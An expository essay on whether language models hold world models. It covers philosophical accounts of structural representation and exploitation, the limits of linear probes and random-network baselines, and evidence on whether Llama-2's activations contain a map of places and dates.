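Philosophers studying minds have asked what makes a brain state represent something. Many think structural matches are part of the answer, but they agree that the brain must also use, or "exploit", the match. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, applies this idea to language models, drawing mainly on the philosopher Nicholas Shea.

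A standard example, used by Shea, is the hippocampus, a part of the rat's brain involved in navigation. It contains "place cells", each of which fires mostly when the rat is in one familiar location. Cells for neighbouring locations strongly excite each other, so the connections between cells match the layout of the rat's surroundings. Several theories of route planning propose that the rat can activate these cells without moving and use the connections to find the shortest way to a goal. If so, the match helps explain how the rat reaches the goal.

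This is also a good answer to Newman. He wanted a definite relation, and an outside observer could choose any of countless relations between brain cells. In Shea's account, the brain's processing determines which relations are candidates. Williams repeats an example of Shea's in which neurons differ slightly in colour, and their hues happen to correspond to something in the person's environment. The hues don't represent anything, because no process in the brain responds to them.

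Williams divides exploitation into two conditions. *Causal sensitivity* requires that later processing respond to the internal relation. The hues of neurons fail this condition. *Success relevance* requires that the system's success at its tasks depend on how well the internal relation matches the external one. Williams imagines that distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain happen to match the distances between asteroids in a faraway galaxy. Even if the frog's brain is sensitive to those internal distances, the match fails the second condition because the asteroids have nothing to do with how the frog catches flies.

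Artiga (2026) argues in *Understanding Structural Representations* that exploiting a structural match can be almost as easy as having one. Some crickets have hearing cells that respond to the ultrasound of hunting bats. Suppose such a cell fires 50 times as fast when on as when off, and that ultrasound has 20,000 times the frequency of ordinary background noise. The relation between the two firing rates then matches the relation between the two sounds, and the cricket escapes from bats because the match holds. On a loose definition, the cell contains a structural representation, even though it only detects bats, much as a smoke alarm detects smoke.

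Artiga then considers a stricter definition that requires the system to use the relations between its states as well as the states themselves. Someone who travels from Paris to Berlin with a map uses the distance between the two dots, and not only what each dot stands for. The cricket reacts to "on" and to "off" but never compares them, so it no longer qualifies. Artiga still doubts that stricter definitions solve the theory's problem, because the added requirements may provide all of the explanation. That may not matter much for this debate, since researchers who want to know whether a language model contains something like a map can test for the stricter kind of use.

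Williams asks for evidence that the network is sensitive to *relations between* activations, and points out that altering an activation and observing the effect doesn't yet test this. For example, Radford's team held the sentiment neuron at two values and got two kinds of text, but one would expect the same result from a detector with an on state and an off state. To show that the network uses the neuron as a scale, they would have needed to test intermediate values and show that equal steps along the scale have similar effects on the tone.

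### Colours and capital cities

Williams looks for evidence of exploitation in language models, starting with a study of colour. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues tested BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three language models trained only on text. They compared the models' activations for colour words with CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space in which the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look to people.

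In their first test, they took the 18 most common colour words and measured how similar the activations were for each pair of words. They also measured how similar the colours themselves were in CIELAB. They then compared the two sets of similarities using a rank correlation called Kendall's τ. Ignoring ties, it is

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D},$$

where $C$ is the number of comparisons in which both sets agree about which of two similarities is greater, and $D$ is the number in which they disagree. BERT's best layer scored 0.26 when the colour words appeared in ordinary sentences. That means agreement about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The match is modest but statistically significant, and it disappeared when Abdou and colleagues shuffled the colours.

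Their second test used a linear probe to predict CIELAB coordinates. Following Hewitt and Liang's method, they subtracted the probe's score on shuffled colours from its score on the real ones. The best results for BERT and ELECTRA were 0.76 and 0.78.

These results are hard to interpret because much simpler methods did nearly as well. Static word embeddings scored 0.23 on the first test and 0.72 on the second, and raw statistics about which words appear near each colour word scored 0.70 to 0.72 on the second. Abdou and colleagues conclude that large language models encode the structure of colour markedly better than the simple methods, but most of what the linear probe found was available from word counts. By Li and colleagues' standard, it is uncertain how much of this colour model the networks learned.

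Williams raises the related concern that the statistics of colour words also match colour space, because people talk about colours in ways that reflect how colours look. A language model might exploit a match between its activations and those statistics, and its match with real colours would then be a side effect. Consistent with this, Abdou and colleagues found that colour words that often occur in set phrases, such as "Red Army" or "Black Death", matched colour space less well. Williams thinks the study shows a match but doesn't show that the models exploit it.

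He finds better evidence of causal sensitivity in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2023). Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick gave GPT-2 Medium, a small language model from 2019, the capital of France and asked for the capital of Poland. They converted the residual stream into a prediction after every layer. The top prediction was "Poland" until the MLP in layer 19 added its vector, and then it became "Warsaw".

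Merullo and colleagues saved that vector and used it to replace the MLP outputs in several late layers while the model processed a repeated, meaningless pattern unrelated to capitals, such as "table mug free China". The model's top prediction changed from "China" to "Beijing", so the vector seems to work as a general instruction to replace a country with its capital.

The vector didn't always work. In tests on a list of 248 countries and territories, it raised the correct capital from about tenth place to about third among the model's predictions, and the capital came first in 21.3% of cases. In about 37% of cases the vector had no real effect. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model only weakly associated less frequently mentioned countries with their capitals. Occasionally the vector produced the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia.

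This is stronger evidence than a probe could provide, but it falls short of what Williams needs. The experiment shows that adding a particular vector has a similar effect for many countries, but not that the model works out the step from "France" to "Paris" and then takes the same step from "Poland". Williams calls that mechanism a somewhat speculative extension of the findings. If the model does work this way, it is sensitive to a relation between activations, at least for capitals.

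### If Poland moved its capital

Success relevance is harder to establish because it depends on what a language model's task is. Williams imagines that Poland officially moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. For a short time the news doesn't spread, and most people go on writing that the capital is Warsaw. Nobody retrains the language model, so it gives the same answer as before.

The model still answers "Warsaw", and nothing inside it has changed. That answer is now wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but still right if its task is to predict what people are likely to write. Success relevance concerns whichever match explains the model's success. A model that succeeds by naming real capitals needs internal states that match political geography, while one that succeeds by predicting text needs only states that match the text.

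To decide between these tasks, Williams uses Shea's idea that a system's history determines what counts as success. A frog will snap at any small dark thing that flies past. The habit survived because such things were usually nutritious flies, so a frog that swallows a plastic pellet has failed. For language models, the relevant history is training, and next-token prediction favours likely continuations whether or not they are true. Williams concludes that a model trained only in this way has the task of producing likely text.

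Many models then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and developers use its scores to train the language model further. If the raters prefer helpful and honest answers, training favours true answers partly because they are true. Williams therefore thinks these models can acquire the task of giving correct answers, in which case "Warsaw" would be a failure.

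One objection is that raters can reward only what they believe. If they hadn't heard about Kraków, they would have preferred "Warsaw" too. Williams could reply that the same is true of the frog, which can't tell a fly from a pellet, and that what matters is why the habit was usually worth reinforcing. This reply seems reasonable for facts that raters usually get right, but less convincing for subjects on which most of them are wrong.

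Williams allows that a network trained only to predict text could have a model of the world. It might work out the true capital of Poland first and then adjust its answer to suit the text, for instance when the text imitates somebody who is bad at geography. Or it might go straight from the word "Poland" to the word "Warsaw". Either mechanism would predict text well.

Williams proposes an experiment to determine whether a model exploits its activations' match with the facts or their match with word statistics. It uses cases where the two differ, such as Australia, which people may well mention more often with Sydney than with Canberra, its capital. A researcher would adjust the activations in some layer to match the real capitals more closely, and separately adjust them to match the word statistics more closely. The adjustment that improves performance more would show which match the model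 exploits. For a model with only next-token training, better performance means more accurate predictions of text, and for a model with RLHF it means more correct answers. Williams notes that an existing experiment on city locations comes close, but it altered only the match with real geography.

### What a probe adds to each repair

Under Li and colleagues' definition, a good probe score is direct evidence for the basic equation, provided that the chosen readouts are linear functions. Probes can also test whether a model is learned or emergent, but in that test a high score from the input counts against it. If a probe predicts some property with an R² of 0.90 from the activations and 0.88 from the input, the network has contributed little. Papers that report only the score from the activations don't show how much the network contributed. To find out whether the model is causal, a researcher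 has to intervene, and a score from one kind of text can't show how far a local model extends.

For the philosophers' repair, a probe mainly gives experimenters a definite relation to test. Later layers could plausibly be causally sensitive to a linear relation, since each transformer layer begins by taking weighted sums of the residual stream. But the probe would score just as well if every later layer ignored that relation. The probe is even less informative about success relevance. A country's capital is usually also the city that people mention most often with that country, so a probe that predicts one will usually predict the other. The researcher chooses which of the two to use as labels, and that choice does not affect which one explains the model's success.

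Decodability can also draw attention to the wrong structure. A linear probe on a rat's place cells could probably recover the rat's location, because each cell fires in a particular place. But the map the rat is thought to use to plan a route is in the connections between the cells, so a probe that reads only their activity at one moment would miss it.

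## Can a linear probe succeed when the network has learned nothing about the world?

A linear probe can score well on an untrained network. Some of these probes fail on new examples. Others still succeed, either because a wide network with random weights makes many properties linearly readable, or because the property was already readable from the network's input. To find out whether training contributed anything, a researcher has to compare the probe's score on the trained network with its score on an untrained version.

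### More activations than examples

Suppose a researcher fits a probe with no penalty on $n$ examples, and each example has $d$ activations, where $d$ is at least as large as $n$. Suppose also that the examples are in general position, which here means that no example's activation vector is a weighted sum of the others. Then the weights

$$W = A^\top (AA^\top)^{-1}Y$$

give $AW = Y$ exactly, whatever labels $Y$ contains. A residual-stream vector in the largest Llama-2 model has 8,192 entries, so a probe fitted on 5,000 places could match all their coordinates perfectly, and it could match them just as well after somebody had shuffled the coordinates at random.

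Having more examples than activations reduces overfitting but doesn't eliminate it. If ordinary least squares is fitted to random labels with $d$ activations and $n$ examples, its average R² on those examples is about $d/n$. For 8,192 activations and the 39,585 places in Gurnee and Tegmark's dataset, that is about 0.21. On held-out places, the same probe would usually do slightly worse than guessing the mean, which is why only held-out scores count.

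### Control tasks

Held-out examples can still be too similar to the ones used to fit the probe. When a probe predicts parts of speech, the test sentences are new, but most of their words also appear in the fitting sentences, so a probe that has memorised each word's usual tag will do well.

Hewitt and Liang measured this with their random word tags, which they call a control task. They define a probe's selectivity as

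$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

The linear probe on ELMo had a selectivity of 26.0 percentage points and the MLP probe only 4.5.

Selectivity can also change how two networks compare. A linear probe reached 96.6% accuracy on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors as input. On accuracy alone, training the layers seems to have added almost nothing. But selectivity was 31.4 on ELMo's second layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can easily identify individual words from the untrained network's activations and rely on them, but has to use more of other information in ELMo's second layer. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect.

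*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike real language. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best possible model for the control task therefore just memorises each word's tag, so the score gives little information about whether a probe could learn a task that depends on context.

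More recent work adapts the control to the shortcut researchers suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an activation vector from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting each vector's position in the reasoning. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among vectors from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

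A useful control for a probe that decodes a world map would have to assign random positions to something that place names share, such as their country. Random labels for individual names would be useless, because each name occurs only once and no probe could predict the label of a held-out name.

### Random features

A layer with random weights computes many arbitrary nonlinear functions of its input, and a weighted sum of enough of them can approximate almost any smooth function. Kutluozen and colleagues apply this classical result to probes.

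Suppose a researcher wants to decode $k$ properties of an input $x$. Let $\psi_\omega(x)$ be the feature that a random setting of the weights, $\omega$, produces. The result assumes that each property $z_j$ is a weighted average over all possible random features:

$$z_j(x) = \mathbb{E}_\omega[\beta_j(\omega)\,\psi_\omega(x)].$$

Suppose also that no feature is ever larger than $K$ in size, and that the mean square of the weights $\beta_j$ is at most $R^2$ (here $R$ is just a bound, unrelated to a probe's score). If the network has at least

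$$d = \frac{kK^2R^2}{\varepsilon\delta}$$

random features, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ some linear readout recovers the properties with a total mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon$.

The proof involves no training and treats the network's $d$ random features as a sample from all possible features, much as a poll samples voters. Averaging the features with the weights $\beta_j$ gives the right answer in expectation, with an expected squared error of at most $K^2R^2/d$ for each property. Summing over the $k$ properties gives a bound of $kK^2R^2/d$. The stated probability then follows from Markov's inequality, which limits how often a nonnegative quantity can greatly exceed its average.

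Kutluozen and colleagues tested the prediction in a simulation with two hidden variables, which they drew uniformly from a square. They turned each pair into 256 numbers by applying fixed random cosine functions, then passed those numbers to a small MLP. They varied the MLP's width, which is the number of activations available to the probe, from 4 to 1,024. When the MLP's weights were random, the probe's R² on held-out points rose steadily with width and was close to 1 by a width of about 100. Except at very small widths, one couldn't tell from the probe's score whether the network was random or had been trained to output the two variables.

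The random network in this simulation has learned nothing, but its internal states have relations that match those between the hidden variables, so it meets a loose version of the structure-preserving definition of a world model.

This simulation is close to the best case for random features, because it has only two hidden variables and the 256 inputs are themselves random features of them. The bound depends heavily on $R$, which is large for functions that change abruptly. Mali and Bali differ by one letter but are on different continents, so latitude is not a smooth function of spelling. An untrained network that received only letters would probably need a very large number of features before a probe could locate places it wasn't fitted on. A language model's layers, however, receive token embeddings, which training has already shaped.

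### Information that was already in the input

Kutluozen and colleagues also built SVG-World, a set of computer-drawn scenes containing four people and two animals, and probed image models for the figures' positions. A probe on DINOv3, an image model trained without labels, had an average R² of 0.91, while a probe on the same architecture with random weights scored 0.66. Training raised the score, but a linear probe on the images themselves, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, scored higher than both, at 0.995.

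DINOv3 may still have learned something, since it condenses each image into 768 activations, while the shrunken image has 3,072 numbers. Training seems to have helped most with the small animals, whose positions the untrained version mostly lost. But nobody could infer from the 0.91 alone that the network had learned to locate anything. Kutluozen and colleagues separately report that in ResNet-50, an older image model, the untrained network scored slightly higher than the trained one, 0.95 against 0.93.

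Information can be present in an input without being obvious. Consider again a network that receives a pendulum's position at regular intervals. No single reading contains the pendulum's speed. For small swings, though, the velocity $v$ at time $t$ is exactly

$$v(t) = \frac{\omega}{2\sin(\omega\tau)}\,\big[x(t+\tau) - x(t-\tau)\big],$$

where $x$ is the position, $\tau$ is the time between readings and $\omega$ here is the pendulum's frequency. This is a weighted sum of two readings, so a linear probe on the raw input would get an R² of 1.

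Takens's theorem, which Li and colleagues applied to such networks, also holds for far more complicated systems. If $n$ numbers describe the state of a system that evolves by a fixed smooth rule, then under mild conditions $2n+1$ successive readings of a single quantity contain a smoothly distorted copy of the state. The distortion may be nonlinear, so a linear probe may not be able to recover the state from the raw readings. But random features can approximate smooth functions, so passing the readings through a wide enough untrained layer should make the state linearly decodable.

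For text, *What you can cram into a single vector* (2018) similarly reports that an untrained recurrent network, which processes a sentence one word at a time, does very well on probes for sentence properties. Its inputs were pretrained word embeddings, and its random weights preserved some information about word order.

### Choosing a baseline

Li and colleagues require that a world model be "learned", meaning that an equally simple readout of the input would not do as well. Training a probe on the raw input tests this directly. Probing an untrained network with the same design is a slightly different test, which shows how much the architecture and its random features contribute. A researcher can also keep a language model's trained embeddings and randomise only the layers above them, to see what training those layers adds.

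The choice matters a lot, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) demonstrates. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" that predicted the emotions in the pictures. The paper compares probes on BERT with probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies and computes

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as well}}{100 + 1}.$$

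For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of BERT did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random copies. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is linearly available from the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers. Embeddings can also contain geographic information. In Pythia-160m, a small language model, a probe on the embeddings alone predicted the coordinates of places with an R² of about 0.45.

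A baseline also has to be a fair comparison. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) studies whether models represent who did what to whom in a sentence, using a readout that retrains the token embeddings as well as the final weights. Its random baseline retrains the same parameters, because otherwise the embeddings' contribution would be wrongly attributed to the pretrained layers.

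The choice of ridge penalty can exaggerate the benefit of training, and this is easy to miss. Untrained networks tend to have activations with much less variance, so a probe needs larger weights to read them, and the same penalty lowers its score more. When Kutluozen and colleagues fixed the penalty in advance, the untrained DINOv3 scored 0.33 on SVG-World and the trained version scored 0.88. When they tuned the penalty, the scores were 0.66 and 0.91. Fixing the penalty therefore more than doubled the apparent benefit of training, from 0.25 to 0.55.

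### Predicting the activations from the world

Kutluozen and colleagues go further and argue that a probe that beats its baselines isn't enough to establish a "linear world model". They reserve that term for networks in which a linear function of the world's properties accounts for most of the variance in the activations. They propose three tests.

The first runs the probe backwards. Instead of predicting the properties $z$ from the activations $f$, the researcher predicts the activations from the properties with the best-fitting weights $W_{\text{rev}}$ and constant $\mu$, and computes

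$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x) - W_{\text{rev}}z(x) - \mu\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x) - \mathbb{E}f\|^2}.$$

For example, suppose a network has ten activations with equal variance. Two of them are exactly the properties of interest and the other eight are unrelated. An ordinary probe gets a perfect score, but the reverse R² is only 2/10, or 0.2.

The second test, spectral concentration, finds the directions in which the activations vary most and measures how well a linear function of the properties predicts position along them. The third test checks whether a probe still works outside the conditions used to fit it. In the simulation, this meant fitting the probe on points near the centre of the square and testing it on points farther out.

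At a width of 1,024, the simulated networks scored as follows.

| Network | Ordinary probe, R² | Reverse R² | Spectral concentration | R² outside the fitted range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 | Close to 1 | 1.00 |
| Random weights | 1.00 | About 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

Weight decay penalizes large weights during training. Kutluozen and colleagues think it helps because reading a variable from a low-variance direction takes large weights, so the penalty pushes the variables into high-variance directions. Reverse prediction separated the trained networks from the random one at every width, while the other two tests did so clearly only in narrower networks.

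The tests on real networks all used vision models, so they don't show how a language model would score. On SVG-World, the reverse R² of six vision transformers was between 0.17 and 0.26 after training and between 0.02 and 0.03 with random weights. Part of the shortfall from 1 is unavoidable, because twelve positions can't account for all the variation in hundreds of activations. But the trained models reached only about a third of the maximum their activations allowed. Training clearly added structure related to the positions, but the trained models were still far from being linear world models.

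A low score rules out only this linear kind of model. Suppose a network stored the time of year as a point on a circle and its activations contained nothing else. A linear function of the date would predict the activations with an R² of only about 0.30, even though the network encoded the date perfectly.

High reverse-prediction scores don't establish a linear world model either. On dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes on plain backgrounds, the untrained DINOv3 had a reverse R² of 0.61 and the trained one 0.09. On 3D Shapes, a similar dataset, the raw pixels scored 0.84. Properties like position and colour account for much of the variation in the pixels of these images, so a random network that stays close to its input also scores high. Reverse prediction therefore needs the same baselines as an ordinary probe.

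### Small shares of variance

One reply to Kutluozen and colleagues is that share of variance is the wrong thing to measure, because a network can depend on a feature that explains little of the variance in its activations. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an MLP that learned to report two independent features of its input, one a simple linear function and the other highly nonlinear. It got both right on every held-out example. In the layer just before the output, the linear feature explained over 50% of the variance and the nonlinear one about 5%, even though the network's last step was a linear classification for both.

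The gap arose partly because networks tend to learn easy features first, and it narrowed when the researchers trained the network on the hard feature first. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which reports the original experiments, warns that methods that favour high-variance features may miss others that are important to a network's computations.

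This reply seems right, though limited in scope. A low reverse R² shows that a set of properties doesn't dominate the activations, but the network could still compute and use them. Kutluozen and colleagues don't expect general-purpose networks to meet their strict definition, and their results fit this view. The ordinary probe's R² rose from 0.86 in the smallest DINOv3 model they tested to 0.91 in the largest, while the reverse R² fell from 0.26 to 0.17.

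## Does a decodable map of places and dates show that a language model contains one?

Linear probes can recover a world map from Llama-2's activations. Most of the map's accuracy comes from putting places in the right country, and static word embeddings already contain a less precise version of it. But these facts don't account for all the geographic information in the activations, and what a model learns from word statistics may still be a map.

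### Six sets of names

The world map was one of six experiments. Gurnee and Tegmark also fitted probes for places in the United States and in New York City, the years historical figures died (from 1000 BC to AD 2000), the release dates of songs, films and books since 1950, and the dates of *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020. For the world map they kept only places whose Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views in three years, because a model may never have learned about obscure ones. They also changed names such as "Dallas County, Iowa" to "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the last token, which the probe uses, would not be the name of the state.

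The table gives the R² of their probes on held-out names.

| Dataset | Names | Llama-2-7B, linear | Llama-2-70B, linear | Llama-2-70B, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
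| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The nonlinear probes did hardly any better than the linear ones, and sometimes did worse. Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Larger models scored higher, and Llama-2 models scored well above Pythia models, an older family. Gurnee and Tegmark suspected this was because Llama-2 was trained on almost seven times as much text. Asking for a place's location in the prompt made little difference. To their surprise, putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores.

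Gurnee and Tegmark described representations of space and time as "basic ingredients" of a world model, but wrote that these don't amount to a dynamic causal world model. They conjectured that such a model might be built on these representations, but said they hadn't shown it. Their evidence bears on whether the network preserves the structure of geography and history, not directly on whether it can predict events or represents their causes.

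The New York result is much weaker than the others. Gurnee and Tegmark thought this was because most of the places are obscure, and suggested that large enough models might eventually form detailed maps of individual cities. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, found a simpler explanation for the score by predicting the coordinates from spelling alone, using counts of the two- to four-character sequences in each name. Many New York names include a borough or a number, and this method reached an R² of 0.33 there, only slightly below the language model's 0.36.

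Spelling also gave an R² of 0.61 for the world and 0.46 for the United States. The world figure is surprisingly high, but place names carry traces of local languages, and some of the names include a state or province. The 70B model's probe still recovered

$$\frac{0.911 - 0.61}{1 - 0.61} \approx 0.77$$

of the variance that spelling left unexplained. At the scale of the world, then, the activations clearly contain geographic information that isn't in the letters.

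### Countries or coordinates?

Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out that the information might still not be about coordinates, and gave the example of a network that represents only which country a place is in. Suppose that such a network has three activations, which are (1, 0, 0) for every Norwegian city, (0, 1, 0) for every Italian city and (0, 0, 1) for every Kenyan city. Suppose also that the fitting sample has the same number of places in each country, with an average latitude of 63° in Norway, 42° in Italy and 0° in Kenya, and so 35° overall. If the labels are differences from 35°, the best weights are 28, 7 and −35, and the probe puts every city at its country's average latitude.

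| Held-out city | True latitude | Probe's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Tromsø | 70° | 63° |
| Oslo | 60° | 63° |
| Milan | 45° | 42° |
| Palermo | 38° | 42° |
| Nairobi | −1° | 0° |
| Mombasa | −4° | 0° |

The squared errors add up to 100 and the squared distances from the mean to about 4,775, so R² is 0.98. Yet the network has the same activation vector for Oslo and Tromsø. Its activations also contain no information about where the countries are, since the three vectors are all equally far apart. If the labels for Norway and Kenya were swapped, the probe would fit equally well with their two weights swapped.

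The real dataset has the same weakness. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, predicted each place's position using only the average position of its true country. The R² was 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than for any of the Llama-2 probes. A score of 0.91 therefore can't show that a model has any information about a place's location beyond its country.

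Gurnee and Tegmark tested the objection by leaving whole countries out of the fitting sample. In the example, if the sample has no Norwegian places, nothing in it determines the first weight, and the ridge penalty keeps it at zero. The probe then places every Norwegian city at 21°, the average for Italy and Kenya. If the network had a direction for latitude itself, the probe could learn it from Italian and Kenyan cities and place Norwegian ones correctly.

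They scored this test by proximity error, the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to a city's true location than the city's own prediction is. Zero is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For the 70B model, the average error was 0.071 when the sample included other places from the same country and 0.164 when it didn't. The error rose from 0.121 to 0.188 for US states, and from 0.262 to 0.433, not far from chance, for New York's boroughs.

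The probes did much better on unseen countries than they could have if the model had only a separate feature for each country, but clearly worse than on countries they were trained on. They tended to put an unseen country in the right direction from the average but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model has learned spatial features of its own, while the probe memorises how to convert them into latitude and longitude.

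They also acknowledged that features for larger or smaller regions could produce the same pattern. Suppose the network in the example has two more activations, one for Sweden and one for "Nordic", and the sample has places in Sweden (average latitude 60°), Italy and Kenya but not Norway. The sample's average latitude is now 34°, so the weights for "Sweden" and "Nordic" have to add up to 26 to put Swedish places at 60°. A small ridge penalty splits this equally, giving each a weight of 13. A Norwegian city activates "Nordic", so the probe puts it at 34 + 13 = 47°, which is north of Italy but 16° south of Norway's average.

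*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) provides some direct evidence for regional features. Its method searches for the functions of a place's location that a linear probe can predict best, instead of assuming that these are latitude and longitude. In Llama-2-7B, the best function for US places was easier to predict than either coordinate. When Modell rotated the functions to make them easier to interpret, many picked out individual states.

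The model may still contain a map. Gurnee and Tegmark conjectured that it stores a position as a combination of nearby reference points at several scales, which they called a hierarchical mesh. A mesh differs from a set of regions only in degree. If the regions overlap enough, knowing which ones a place belongs to narrows down its position. For example, a place that is Nordic, Arctic and on the Atlantic coast can be in only a small part of the world. To count as a map, the features for neighbouring regions must be more alike than those for distant ones. Otherwise, only the probe's labels relate the regions, as with the three separate countries.

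### Neurons for places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark also looked for single neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe. The activity of some of these neurons tracked an item's location or date, regardless of the item's type. For one neuron in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B, activity had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. Nobody trained these neurons on coordinates or dates, which partly addresses the worry that the probe creates the structure.

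They used this neuron to change the model's predictions about when a work was written. They also set individual neurons to zero while the model processed Wikipedia articles, and listed the ten predictions that worsened most for each neuron. With one space neuron set to zero, the loss on "Europe" after "one of the tallest active volcanoes in" rose by 1.97. If the loss is in the usual natural-logarithm units, the probability of "Europe" fell about sevenfold. Another space neuron mattered most for climate classifications and temperatures.

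These results show that the neurons affect some predictions that involve geography. They don't show that the neurons work as coordinates, since a neuron for "in Europe" would help with the volcano just as much. The lists for the two time neurons contain mostly titles of albums and songs, with only a few dates. A neuron that encodes release dates might help the model predict a title, but so might one that responds to pop music of a certain period.

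Modell ran a more thorough test for dates, using 1,400 songs, films and books. Modell added a vector for a chosen year to the activations on the last token of each title, and measured how often the model then gave a release date within two years of the target. The intervention often shifted the answer towards the target. It worked best in the first half of the layers and had no effect from about layer 20 of 32 onwards. Modell didn't run this test for places. *More than Correlation* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2023) found that intervening on spatial representations in two smaller language models, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo, affected next-word prediction and performance on a geographic task.

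### Geography in word statistics

Researchers had recovered geography from text long before Llama-2. As Barenholtz recounts, Louwerse and Zwaan reported in 2009 that latent semantic analysis, an early way of turning word counts into vectors, recovers the relative locations of cities. Gurnee and Tegmark cite a later study in which Louwerse and Benesh did something similar for Middle-earth, using the text of *The Lord of the Rings*.

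In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard probed word2vec and three families of language models, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, for the coordinates of 3,527 cities. They scored each probe by how much lower its average error was than that of a probe fitted on shuffled coordinates. With linear probes, the error was 56% lower for the best language model, the larger version of BERT, and 50% lower for word2vec. With nonlinear probes, word2vec did best. The probes' average errors were between 2,500 and 5,000 km, enough to get the continent roughly right but little more. But larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa did better than smaller ones, and Gurnee and Tegmark think Liétard and colleagues found so little because their models were so small.

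Liétard and colleagues suggest how text could contain geographic information. Copenhagen and Malmö are in different countries, but people often write about the bridge between them. Other cities appear together because they belong to the same municipality or suffered the same natural disaster.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, turn this idea into a theory. They assume that how often two place names occur together, compared with chance, depends only on the distance between the places:

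$$P_{ij} = P_i P_j\, C(d_{ij}).$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability that names $i$ and $j$ appear near each other, $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their overall frequencies, $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the places they name, and $C$ is some function of distance. Word2vec and similar methods in effect find vectors whose products approximate a table of these associations.

Take three towns, A, B and C, evenly spaced along a road. Suppose that the association is 1 for a town with itself, 0.5 for neighbours and 0.25 for the two end towns:

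$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0.25 \\ 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.25 & 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If we subtract the average vector, the towns' vectors vary most along the eigenvector (1, 0, −1), which has an eigenvalue of 0.75. The other direction, (1, −2, 1), has an eigenvalue of about 0.42. Although nobody supplied any coordinates, the main direction puts A at one end, C at the other and B exactly halfway, so a linear probe could recover the towns' positions perfectly.

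With many evenly spaced places, the directions become waves. The longest waves have the largest eigenvalues, and a probe can add waves to approximate a straight line from west to east. Karkada and colleagues prove that, if longer waves always have larger eigenvalues, the probe's relative squared error shrinks at least as fast as $r^{-1/D}$, where $r$ is the number of wave components and $D$ the number of dimensions. On a two-dimensional map, four times as many components should halve the error. This may explain why Gurnee and Tegmark could still recover coordinates after compressing the activations to a few main directions.

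Real places aren't evenly spaced, so Karkada and colleagues checked the theory numerically on the 48 contiguous US states. A model in which only distance affects how often two states' names appear together predicted patterns much like those in word embeddings and in a language model's activations.

The mechanism doesn't require sentences that mention two places together. When Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences between the names of months, word embeddings still arranged the months in a circle in the right order. The order can be recovered from how often each month appears with the many other words that depend on the season, such as "ski" and "beach". They expect geography to work in a similar way.

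### What the language model adds

Barenholtz repeated the world and historical-figure experiments on the same names, but replaced the language model's activations with static vectors. This tested how much of the published result word statistics could explain. Averaging the vectors of the words in each place name gave an R² of 0.50 with GloVe, 0.56 with word2vec and 0.59 with fastText, a similar method. The corresponding Llama-2 scores are between 0.88 and 0.91.

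Barenholtz also compared the vectors of place names with those of other words. The vectors of places farther east were closer to those of British spellings, such as "learnt" and "organising", and those of places farther west were closer to the names of American universities. Southern places were closer to "dengue" and "mozambican". None of these words gives a location, but their similarity to a place name correlates with the place's coordinates, at up to about 0.45.

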